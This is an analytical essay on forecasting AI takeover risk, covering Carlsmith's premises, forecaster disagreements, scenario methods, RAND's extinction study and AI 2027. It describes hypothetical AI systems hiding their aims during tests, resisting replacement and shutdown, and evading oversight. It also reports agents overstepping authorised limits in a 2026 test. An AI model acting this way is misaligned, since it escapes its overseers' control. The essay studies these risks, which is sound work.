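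Carlsmith is unsure how difficult alignment will be. Developers select systems by how they behave on measurable tests, and don't directly control or understand what the systems are aiming at. But developers can also select strongly against any power-seeking they observe, and limit what a system can do. A system that hid its aims would pass the tests, but he doesn't know how common to expect that to be, because the system would have to care about being deployed and also avoid being caught.

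The threshold for a high-impact failure is a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Assuming the earlier premises are true, Carlsmith puts the probability of damage on that scale at 65%. He reasons that less careful companies or governments could deploy the systems that cause it even if others held back, and that others would then feel pressure to keep up. His estimate is not higher because he expects smaller failures to come first as warnings, and because everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid mistakes that cost trillions.

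Disempowerment is a much bigger step than a trillion dollars of damage. Serious incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could fail if AI improved very quickly, or if safe systems were more expensive or less useful than risky ones. They could also fail if systems behaved well for years after deployment because open defiance wasn't yet worth the risk. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95% on catastrophe.

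He would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also has a general doubt about the whole picture, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and notes that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

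When Carlsmith raised his total to above 10% in 2022, he didn't publish new figures for the premises. Quite small increases would be enough to produce the change. For example, if the first five premises were 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, with the sixth unchanged, the product would be 10%. Readers therefore can't tell from the revised total whether he had become more worried about timing, about alignment, or slightly more about everything.

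### What reviewers and superforecasters made of the premises

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities. Six put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 2% or less, and four put it above 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest, at least 77%.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters to assess the same premises. They worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. The table compares their medians with the figures from Carlsmith and two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

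| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

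The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is more than a hundred times Garfinkel's, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise. Kokotajlo is higher on all six, and the differences multiply. Moderate disagreements in the same direction can therefore produce a gap large enough to suggest incompatible views of the world.

The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith in a different way. They gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than he did (42% against 21%), but gave much lower figures than his for the later premises. The largest gap is over disempowerment, to which he gave 40% and they gave 5%. So they thought people were quite likely to build AI systems that are hard to keep from seeking power, but that those systems were very unlikely to end up in charge.

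The superforecasters gave a 40% probability to the premise that takeover would be a catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith calls that premise substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters about it. Without it, their probabilities multiply to about 0.5% for takeover itself, compared with his 5.4%.

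The exercise changed Carlsmith's mind only a little. The forecasters' written arguments didn't persuade him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions with such distant deadlines, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He concedes that a forecaster's skill may lie in how much weight to give each consideration, which might not show up in a written argument.

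### Does multiplying give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that people who break an event into many steps and multiply the probabilities will usually underestimate how likely the event is. He calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may fail to account for the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that two steps both depend on whether the world's institutions are careless, and that there is a 50% chance they are. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if they are careless and a 10% chance if they aren't. Considered alone, each step is 50% likely, and multiplying gives 25%. But if the first step has happened, the institutions are probably careless, which makes the second step 82% likely. The probability of both steps happening is therefore 50% × 82%, or 41%.

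People may also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the joint probability is 74%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step will get 26% at most, and adding more steps makes the shortfall worse.

Takeover might also skip a step. A company could deploy a dangerous system by accident, for example, without finding it attractive, or researchers could build one out of curiosity when there was little money in it. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He thinks the other two problems are real as well, but he points out that some events do need many things to go a certain way, and that guessing the total in one go can hide how many. (People also tend to find a detailed story more likely than the bare event it contains, an error that matters more for scenarios.)

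As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again. The check is weak, as he more or less says himself, because he was already used to the six-premise version and deliberately kept his answers consistent with it.

Soares used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%, and thought that was probably too low because he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy. He said the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% was large enough to imply real disagreement about the world, not just about arithmetic, and most of his review is about that disagreement.

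He expects that when dangerous systems arrive, developers will be under pressure and will deploy systems they can see are unsafe, perhaps because a government already has a copy and is about to do something riskier. In his view, this ends badly if alignment takes longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless use of one, even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard. Carlsmith expects that period to include years of useful work on systems that are already somewhat dangerous. He also thinks that if the head of an AI company saw a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, they would do much more than retrain it until the plans stopped appearing.

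Soares also objects that Carlsmith breaks the wrong outcome into steps. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe depend on six things all happening, so any one of them failing to happen would prevent it. Soares thinks survival is what needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, similarly noted that Carlsmith considers how humanity might avoid a catastrophe by 2070, but could instead consider how humanity would reach a state in which the danger is over. Suppose reaching that state requires the first developer to succeed at alignment, every later developer to succeed as well, and nobody to steal and misuse a system. If each condition has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of safety is 51%. Someone who gives those answers and also gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from a list like Carlsmith's has contradictory beliefs, unless the deadline or the definition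 of danger accounts for the difference.

Research on judgement suggests that the way an outcome is broken down affects how probable it seems. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that an outcome seems more probable when someone spells out the different ways it could happen. In their experiments, people gave separate probabilities for death from heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause. These added up to more than the probability other people gave for death from natural causes as a whole, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming specific causes reminds people of possibilities they overlook when given only the general description.

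Applied to takeover, the theory predicts a bias whose direction depends on who lists the possibilities. Each of Carlsmith's premises points to a way of avoiding catastrophe: APS systems don't arrive, nobody has much reason to build them, alignment turns out to be manageable, and so on. His format therefore lists six routes to safety but treats catastrophe as a single outcome, which should make safety seem more likely. Listing different routes to takeover should make takeover seem more likely. The obvious precaution is to list the routes to both outcomes and check whether the probabilities add up to 100%.

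There is a little direct evidence on the size of the effect. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked for the probability of each of a set of steps based on Carlsmith's, and also asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe if someone invents it. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while the average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps therefore lowered the estimates by roughly a fifth to a quarter, though respondents answered both kinds of question and may have adjusted their answers to be consistent. A bias of that size is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the fifteenfold gap between Carlsmith's and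 Soares's estimates.

The superforecasters' numbers are unreliable evidence of a larger effect. They gave 1% overall and their medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but a product of medians can differ from the median of the products even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. For example, if three people judge two steps at 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the median for each step is 50%, and the medians multiply to 25%. The individual products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so their median is 9%. In the superforecasters' first round, when they worked alone, the gap was reversed. Their medians multiplied to 0.9%, and their median overall answer was 0.3%.

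### Bates and the difference between a mean and a median

Bates, a health economist, used the survey as a starting point. He thinks that multiplying single best guesses makes the risk look too high when people are so unsure about each step that its probability could be 1% or close to 100%.

Suppose, for example, that takeover needs three steps, and that you think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 37%, so the average of the product is 37% × 37% × 37%, or about 5%. But the median of the product, the middle value of the 27 equally likely combinations, is only 0.1%. A single low value makes the whole product small, and high values elsewhere can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. Nearly three quarters of the 5% average comes from the one combination in which all three steps are certain.

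Bates borrowed his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer for the first step, another respondent's for the next, and so on, then multiplies them. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. He concludes that the risk from out-of-control AGI is more likely than not under 3%. His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, like the lower of Freitas-Groff's two averages for extinction. The ordinary mean of the same results is about 9.6%.

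Critics replied that decisions should be based on the ordinary mean. If you are unsure whether a risk is 0.1% or 50%, the probability you should act on is the average of the two, weighted by how likely you think each is. One commenter gave the extreme case of a 99% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible. The geometric mean is then zero, even though the overall chance of catastrophe is 99%. Expected harm also depends on the mean. In the three-step example, a takeover that killed eight billion people would have an expected toll of about 400 million, but someone who used the median would put it at 8 million.

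The critics seem right about this. Bates found that most of the expected harm comes from a minority of possible worlds in which the risk is very high, but this does not make the overall probability low. The finding is still useful because it suggests trying to find out which sort of world we are in, and Bates recommends spending much more on that. He also doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible. He writes that if a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of death, he would have to think very hard about it.

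*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion about small risks. In the model, a planner acting for humanity as a whole weighs faster growth from AI against the chance of extinction. The planner would pay large sums to reduce even a low risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop the technology at all. The planner favours accepting the risk only if extra wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit, and even then would pay a lot for safety. Lowering the risk estimate from 9.6% to 1.6% would therefore change how much to spend on safety, but would hardly remove the case for spending.

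Another objection is that Bates's method shuffles answers between people, combining one person's answer on alignment with another's on disempowerment as though the two were unrelated. But people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the steps. If one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99% for each, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because almost every mixture contains several of the optimist's low figures. When Bates kept each person's answers together in his own data, the mean was about 17%, compared with 9.6% after shuffling. He thought the difference too small to undermine the approach, but shuffling cut the mean by nearly half.

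These results measure how much 42 forum readers disagree with each other, which is not the same as uncertainty about the world. Bates lists his reliance on the survey among the essay's main weaknesses.

### How timing enters the total

The probability of takeover by a given year depends on both when capable AI arrives and how dangerous it is. To calculate it, a forecaster can divide the future into periods, multiply the chance that capable AI arrives in each period by the chance of takeover by that year if it does, and add up the results. The numbers below are invented.

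| When capable AI arrives | Chance | Chance of takeover by 2050 if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Between 2040 and 2050 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| After 2050 or never | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4% |

Someone who agrees with every figure in the third column but expects AI sooner, with a 50% chance by 2040 and a further 20% by 2050, gets a total of 6%. Someone who agrees with the same figures but expects AI later, with chances of 10% and 20% for those periods, gets 2%. The threefold difference comes entirely from their dates, so arguing about alignment would not resolve it.

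The drop from 10% to 5% in the table could have two causes. AI that arrives in the 2040s has fewer years to take over before the deadline, and people have had longer to prepare for it. Only the extra preparation makes the world safer. Soares, for one, would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. A forecaster could separate the two causes by asking about the chance of takeover within a fixed period after arrival, such as twenty years from the first capable system.

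The choice of deadline also complicates comparisons between studies. Bates asked about catastrophe at any time after the invention of AGI, while Carlsmith asked about catastrophe by 2070 and gave a 35% chance that nobody could build the relevant systems by then. If we assume that the systems do become possible, Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes 7.9%. The superforecasters answered some extra questions that show the same thing. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if it did arrive by then. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for 2070. (The wording differs as well. The same forecasters gave 80% for APS systems by 2070, and Carlsmith wonders whether the two definitions are different enough to justify such a gap.)

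### Which premises have evidence now

Progress since Carlsmith wrote in 2021 bears on some of his premises far more than on others. The timelines premise has the most support. Growiec and Prettner, writing in April 2026, list predicted dates for transformative AI that run from 2027 to 2047, including a median of 2032 on the forecasting site Metaculus. They define it as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, which is a stricter standard than Carlsmith's, since his requires AI to outperform people only on some tasks that bring power. They also note that the computing power and algorithmic efficiency behind leading models have recently grown much faster than Moore's Law, the long-run trend of improvement in computer chips. Carlsmith's estimate of 65% by 2070 now looks low, though most of this evidence is forecast and extrapolation.

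The case for strong incentives has also become more concrete. Growiec and Prettner point out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. They argue that companies will hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors that do so will be faster and cheaper. This is evidence that people will build systems that plan and act for themselves. It is weaker evidence that those systems will understand how power over people could serve their goals, which Carlsmith's definition also requires.

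The most relevant evidence on alignment difficulty is the behaviour of AI agents that go beyond what their developers have authorised, as in the break-in during OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had not intended the break-in and did not prevent it, which counts against the hope that ordinary precautions will be enough. But an agent can overstep its limits to finish a task without wanting lasting power. The incident also caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and a local loss of control is weak evidence about a lasting one.

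If the premises about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty were all certain, and the later figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's original estimates would imply a 26% chance of takeover by 2070 (65% × 40%). The superforecasters' would imply 1.25% (25% × 5%). So even conclusive evidence on half of the argument would leave Carlsmith's estimate about twenty times higher than the superforecasters'. The later figures might change, though, because proof that alignment is very hard could make someone more worried about the steps that follow, as in the example of the careless institutions.

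Incidents are difficult to interpret for those later steps because the same event could raise or lower the estimates. Carlsmith expects early failures to be warnings that lead to better safeguards, so an incident that people respond to well should lower the estimate for disempowerment. Soares expects few useful warnings, since one would have to come from a system capable enough to do great damage but still weak enough for people to stop, and he doubts that governments would react well even if they got one. Both would learn more from how companies and governments change their behaviour after an incident than from the incident itself.

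## Scenarios and tests of their plausibility

A scenario is a connected account of how the world could get from the present to some later state, such as a machine takeover. It includes who does what, and when, which a list of premises leaves out. A believable scenario may still be very unlikely.

Futurists therefore distinguish between possible, plausible and probable futures. They call a future possible if it could conceivably happen, perhaps using knowledge that nobody has yet. It is plausible if it could happen given our current understanding of the world, and probable if it is likely to happen. A takeover that relies on unknown laws of physics is possible at most, while one that relies on software, companies and governments much like today's might be plausible. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about how probable that second kind of takeover is.

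Scenarios need a test of plausibility separate from probability, because every added detail makes a scenario less probable. Any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, though there is nothing strange about getting one. Any detailed account of the next ten years is also improbable, so a planner who kept only probable accounts would have to reject all the detailed ones.

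Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, propose looking for evidence that the events in a scenario could occur. Something similar may have happened before, or be happening somewhere else, or someone may have shown on a small scale that it works. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, are wary of treating plausibility and probability as rival standards. People may find a scenario plausible simply because it fits what they already think, and a useful one may need to cause some discomfort. (Some mathematical theories also use "plausibility" for a number, which is a separate matter.)

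Most people know machine takeover from films, and this familiarity is a particular problem when judging its plausibility. RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, notes that science fiction explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. Resemblance to science fiction is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a scenario, although most of what novelists have imagined never happened.

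### Checking a takeover story

In an invented scenario, a company runs many copies of one AI system, which has acquired a preference for keeping its influence. The system behaves well in every test. Over three years, governments and businesses let it run their power grids, payments and supply chains. When the company announces a replacement, the copies refuse to hand over control, and officials discover that they can't keep essential services going without them. Governments give in, and ten years later no human institution can overrule the system.

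The parts of a story have to be consistent with each other. In this one, the copies act together at the end, but nobody noticed anything suspicious beforehand. Either the copies planned in secret, or they reached the same decision separately because they are identical. The writer has to specify which, because secret planning requires the company's monitoring to fail and the other explanation may not.

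Each step also needs a cause, and "has acquired a preference" doesn't give one. A writer could explain how training rewarded the system for staying in use, but would then have to explain why no test detected the preference. The dependence on a single supplier is easier to defend because something similar has happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded flights around the world. But engineers restored most services within days, and governments have put up with far worse than a few weeks of disruption, so the surrender at the end of the story needs more explanation than the dependence does.

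Three years is probably too short for thousands of organisations to rebuild their operations around AI. According to RAND's review, productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after the factories first adopted it. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a power company's control room around one. The scenario would be more plausible if it took fifteen years, although people would then have more time to notice a problem.

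Other people and organisations would also react. Rival developers would want to sell a substitute, and countries that had bought a different system could help the ones in trouble. The scenario could still happen if every leading system had the same preference, or if the rivals had already gone out of business, but each of these assumptions adds another condition that must hold.

If events were heading this way, some signs should already be visible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before a takeover: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That report came out in February, before the summer break-in by OpenAI's agents,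 and Axios notes that recent agents have acted in ways that resemble the feared rogue systems. A more specific sign of this scenario would be a power company that could no longer operate without its AI supplier. A regulator could test for this by ordering a drill with the AI system switched off.

The scenario is implausible as written, mainly because of its timing and how others react. A longer version with several similar systems would be more plausible. Critics of takeover scenarios often stop after finding one weak step, and people who worry about takeover can dismiss a reassuring scenario just as easily. The failure of one scenario is evidence against takeover in general only if most other routes depend on the same weak step.

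### Listing combinations instead of telling one story

Scenario writers tend to develop the first few stories that occur to them. General morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised in the 1940s, helps them search more widely. An analyst lists the dimensions along which the future could vary, lists a few values for each, and strikes out pairs of values that can't occur together. Every combination without a forbidden pair is a candidate scenario.

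Here is a small grid for takeover.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Ability of the AI systems, compared with a large human organisation | Lower, similar, much higher |
| Who can run them | One developer, a few rivals, anyone |
| Whether people can switch them all off | Yes, no |
| Who controls humanity's future | People, AI systems |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. AI systems can't have lasting control if people can switch them all off, which rules out nine. Systems less able than a large organisation could hardly control everyone, which rules out another three. If anyone can run copies, nobody can switch them all off, which rules out three more. AI systems are in control in six of the remaining 21 combinations.

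The chance of takeover isn't 6 in 21, because the combinations aren't equally likely and their number depends on how finely the analyst divides each dimension. If she splits the final value into two, one where people live comfortably under AI control and one where they live badly, takeover accounts for 12 of 27 combinations, though she has learned nothing new about the world.

Striking out a pair can also be a mistake. People have already downloaded weak AI models in great numbers, and nobody could recall all the copies. An analyst might still rule out weak systems that nobody can switch off, on the grounds that weak systems ought to be easy to stop. Combined with the earlier deletions, this would remove every future in which anyone can run systems of lower ability, which is already the case today. Analysts can easily catch such errors by checking that their deletions don't rule out the current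 world.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI on a much larger scale. A call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, describes a framework of 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, which is the project's word for values. Each dimension, such as how fast AI takes off, had three or four conditions. For the totals to come out right, nine dimensions must have had three conditions and four must have had four, which gives 3⁹ × 4⁴, or just over five million combinations. Nobody can read five million scenarios. But only 852 pairs of conditions come from different dimensions, and a small team could check them all. (Pairs don't catch everything, since three conditions can conflict even when any two of them are compatible.)

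The researchers asked specialists from the public and private sectors to rate how likely each condition was and how far it would raise or lower risk. Another call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, mentions 14 variables and explains that these ratings set the boundaries of the model. The method extends the ordinary risk chart, which plots likelihood against impact, to many dimensions. An analyst can then build scenarios from combinations that respondents thought both likely and harmful.

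Kilian and colleagues report more uncertainty about a scenario with a single powerful AI agent, more confidence that there will be many interacting agents, and more concern about alignment failures and influence-seeking systems. In the small grid, these findings would shift attention from one developer to a few rivals.

These ratings are opinions, and the project told participants that it wasn't trying to predict anything or find precise probabilities. It also posted its calls for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, whose readers worry about AI more than most people do. Because respondents rated conditions one at a time, two conditions that each looked likely could still be unlikely together. Suppose respondents think fast progress and strict international regulation are each 60% likely, but expect regulation mainly if progress is slow. The chance of both occurring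 could then be as low as 20%.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, combined morphological analysis with expert consultation to produce five scenarios for advanced AI. They include a plateau in AI capabilities, a concentration of power in companies, competition between states, and a rapid takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves. Only some of these could lead to machine takeover. Such a set helps readers who have considered only one scenario, although reducing many combinations of factors to five still depends on judgement.

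### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a study by the research organisation RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of the usual probability estimates. They believed the hypothesis but tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

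The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They concluded that even a war using every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. Extinction would require killing almost everyone, because a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team still judged extinction through pathogens plausible, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, but they couldn't rule out extinction from deliberate and much more extreme warming.

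They also identified four things an AI system would need to cause extinction. It would have to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because causing extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They thought it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

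So the hypothesis did badly, though the word "conclusively" makes it hard to say when a scenario would have refuted it. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be immensely difficult to bring about but is "not absurd". He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research, most of which would help even if AI never became dangerous. The Sociable, a news site, reported the study as a wargame with three simulations, but Vermeer describes an analysis by three people. The team therefore relied on its own reasoning about how governments and survivors would react, with no opposing players to surprise it.

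The study's test is stricter than a takeover forecast requires. A system that sought control but left people alive wouldn't need extinction as an objective and could keep relying on human workers. That removes two of the study's four requirements, though the other two remain hard to meet.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objects to the order of events. AI systems that had already taken lasting control could keep trying to cause human extinction for as long as they liked. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, but much less of one to a ruler with unlimited time. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the takeover has already happened, and having unlimited time afterwards would not make the takeover itself any easier.

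### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to describe a takeover in detail, with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would follow from the previous one, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than a hundred readers. Separate forecasts of computing power, security and other topics support the story.

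In the scenario, a fictional American company automates programming in early 2027 and uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By the end of that year the systems are far more capable than people. In one ending, the company races against a Chinese rival, and misaligned systems take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time and a small group of people keeps control.

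The dates depend partly on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system can complete half the time. RAND's review reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a recent acceleration. The authors of *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

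d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months, the projected task length becomes infinite after 50 months. Critics objected that this assumption largely determines the answer. The illustrative figures below show how long it would take to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about one working year.

| Starting task length | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
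|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |

Starting with tasks sixty times shorter delays the predicted date by 30 months if every doubling of task length takes the same time, but by only seven months if each doubling is quicker than the last. The result therefore depends much less on what current systems can do than on whether the doublings get quicker, and the critics thought the authors had too little evidence for that. The authors argued that long tasks may have more in common with each other than short ones do, so a system able to do a year's work needs few new skills to do two years' work. That is a sensible argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the figure should be 10%.

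In December 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. RAND's review, most of which was written by language models with people directing and checking them, says that Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The 2027 figure needs correcting. The authors chose that year because they thought it the single most likely one, but Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was already 2028 when the scenario came out. In an April 2026 update, he and his colleagues put the current doubling time for task length at 4 to 4.5 months, which, taken alone, would bring the dates forward again.

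In early 2026, the AI Futures Project also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that progress on the numerical measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the other predictions were on track. At that pace, events that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. However, the group was grading its own work, and it could have been generous in deciding whether loosely worded predictions were "on track".

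Even independent grading of the predictions for 2025 would not test any of the steps that lead to takeover: AI greatly accelerating its own development, systems acquiring hidden aims, and companies and governments failing to stop them. Those predictions were about how capable, widely used and expensive AI would become, so someone who expected all of that and thought takeover absurd would have earned the same marks.

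Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, anticipated the spread of chatbots and the practice of having models reason step by step. That is better evidence of skill than most AI forecasters can offer. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it did well. It is also better evidence of his judgement about technology than about how people would respond to a hostile AI system.

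### Persuasive detail and the case for preparing anyway

A story as detailed as *AI 2027* can't be more likely than the bare claim that AI will take over, because AI takes over in every world where the whole story happens. The detail can still make the story feel more likely. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that forecasters also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 they surveyed 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14%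 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Analysts asked only about the suspension may not have thought of a good reason for it, while the question about the invasion gave the other group one.

This makes the earlier plausibility checks awkward to use, because they require a writer to supply a cause for every step, and each added cause makes the story more convincing but less probable. A reader should therefore estimate the chance of takeover before reading the scenario, and revise it afterwards only if the story revealed a route to takeover, or a weakness in people's defences, that the reader hadn't considered.

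Many scenario planners say they aren't trying to predict anything. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, or an attack on the scale of 9/11, without first agreeing on how likely it is. RAND's review recommends treating AGI the same way. Planners would choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, especially ones nobody has prepared for, and work out what to do. The review favours measures that would be worthwhile in many different futures, such as having government experts who can test AI systems. Rehearsing a scenario can also expose confusion among the people who would have to respond. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations changed dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

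The reply is persuasive for many cheap precautions, but planners can't avoid probability altogether. Suppose a plan would certainly prevent a takeover that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the plan costs $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever takeover is more than 0.1% likely. Carlsmith's original figures imply 5.4% by 2070 and the superforecasters' imply about 0.5%, so the plan is worth buying on either estimate. If it costs $20 billion, the threshold rises to 2%, and the plan is worth buying only on Carlsmith's estimate. RAND's review acknowledges the difficulty, warning that an appeal to catastrophic risks can justify almost any level of spending.

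The reply also doesn't fully cover *AI 2027*, which had predictive accuracy as a stated aim. Readers can fairly use it to prepare, but they can also judge it by the accuracy of its dates.

Preparation also requires noticing when a scenario has begun. RAND's review suggests reassessing plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if they automate more than half of AI research. It advises against tying an automatic response to any such threshold, because experts will dispute what reaching it means. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single such result changed policy much.

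Scenarios can also change what they describe. The review gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers planned around. A takeover scenario could instead make takeover less likely by prompting governments to guard against it. If no takeover followed, it would be very hard to tell whether the scenario had been wrong or the precautions had worked.

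## Forecasting tournaments and platforms

A scenario reflects the judgement of the few people who write it, whereas a forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and rewards those who answer well. A forecasting platform does much the same without an end date.

The 0.38% and 3% chances of extinction from AI quoted earlier come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its organizers, Karger and colleagues, had written in March of that year that ordinary tournaments don't produce forecasts of existential risk that anyone can act on. They therefore rewarded participants for persuading each other as well as for accuracy, partly to find out whether people who were good at both might forecast the distant future better.

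### Who took part and how it worked

The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts. The experts had applied to take part, and two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, with a third person settling disagreements. Published accounts differ on whether there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. The first count looks right, because the tournament's data include answers from 88 superforecasters on extinction from AI. Only 29 AI experts answered that question. The other experts specialised in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

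The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally revised their answers after seeing another team's arguments. They used anonymous usernames and held most of their discussions in written comments. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

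The organisers could promise to pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. Questions about later dates, such as 2100, would resolve too late for this, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

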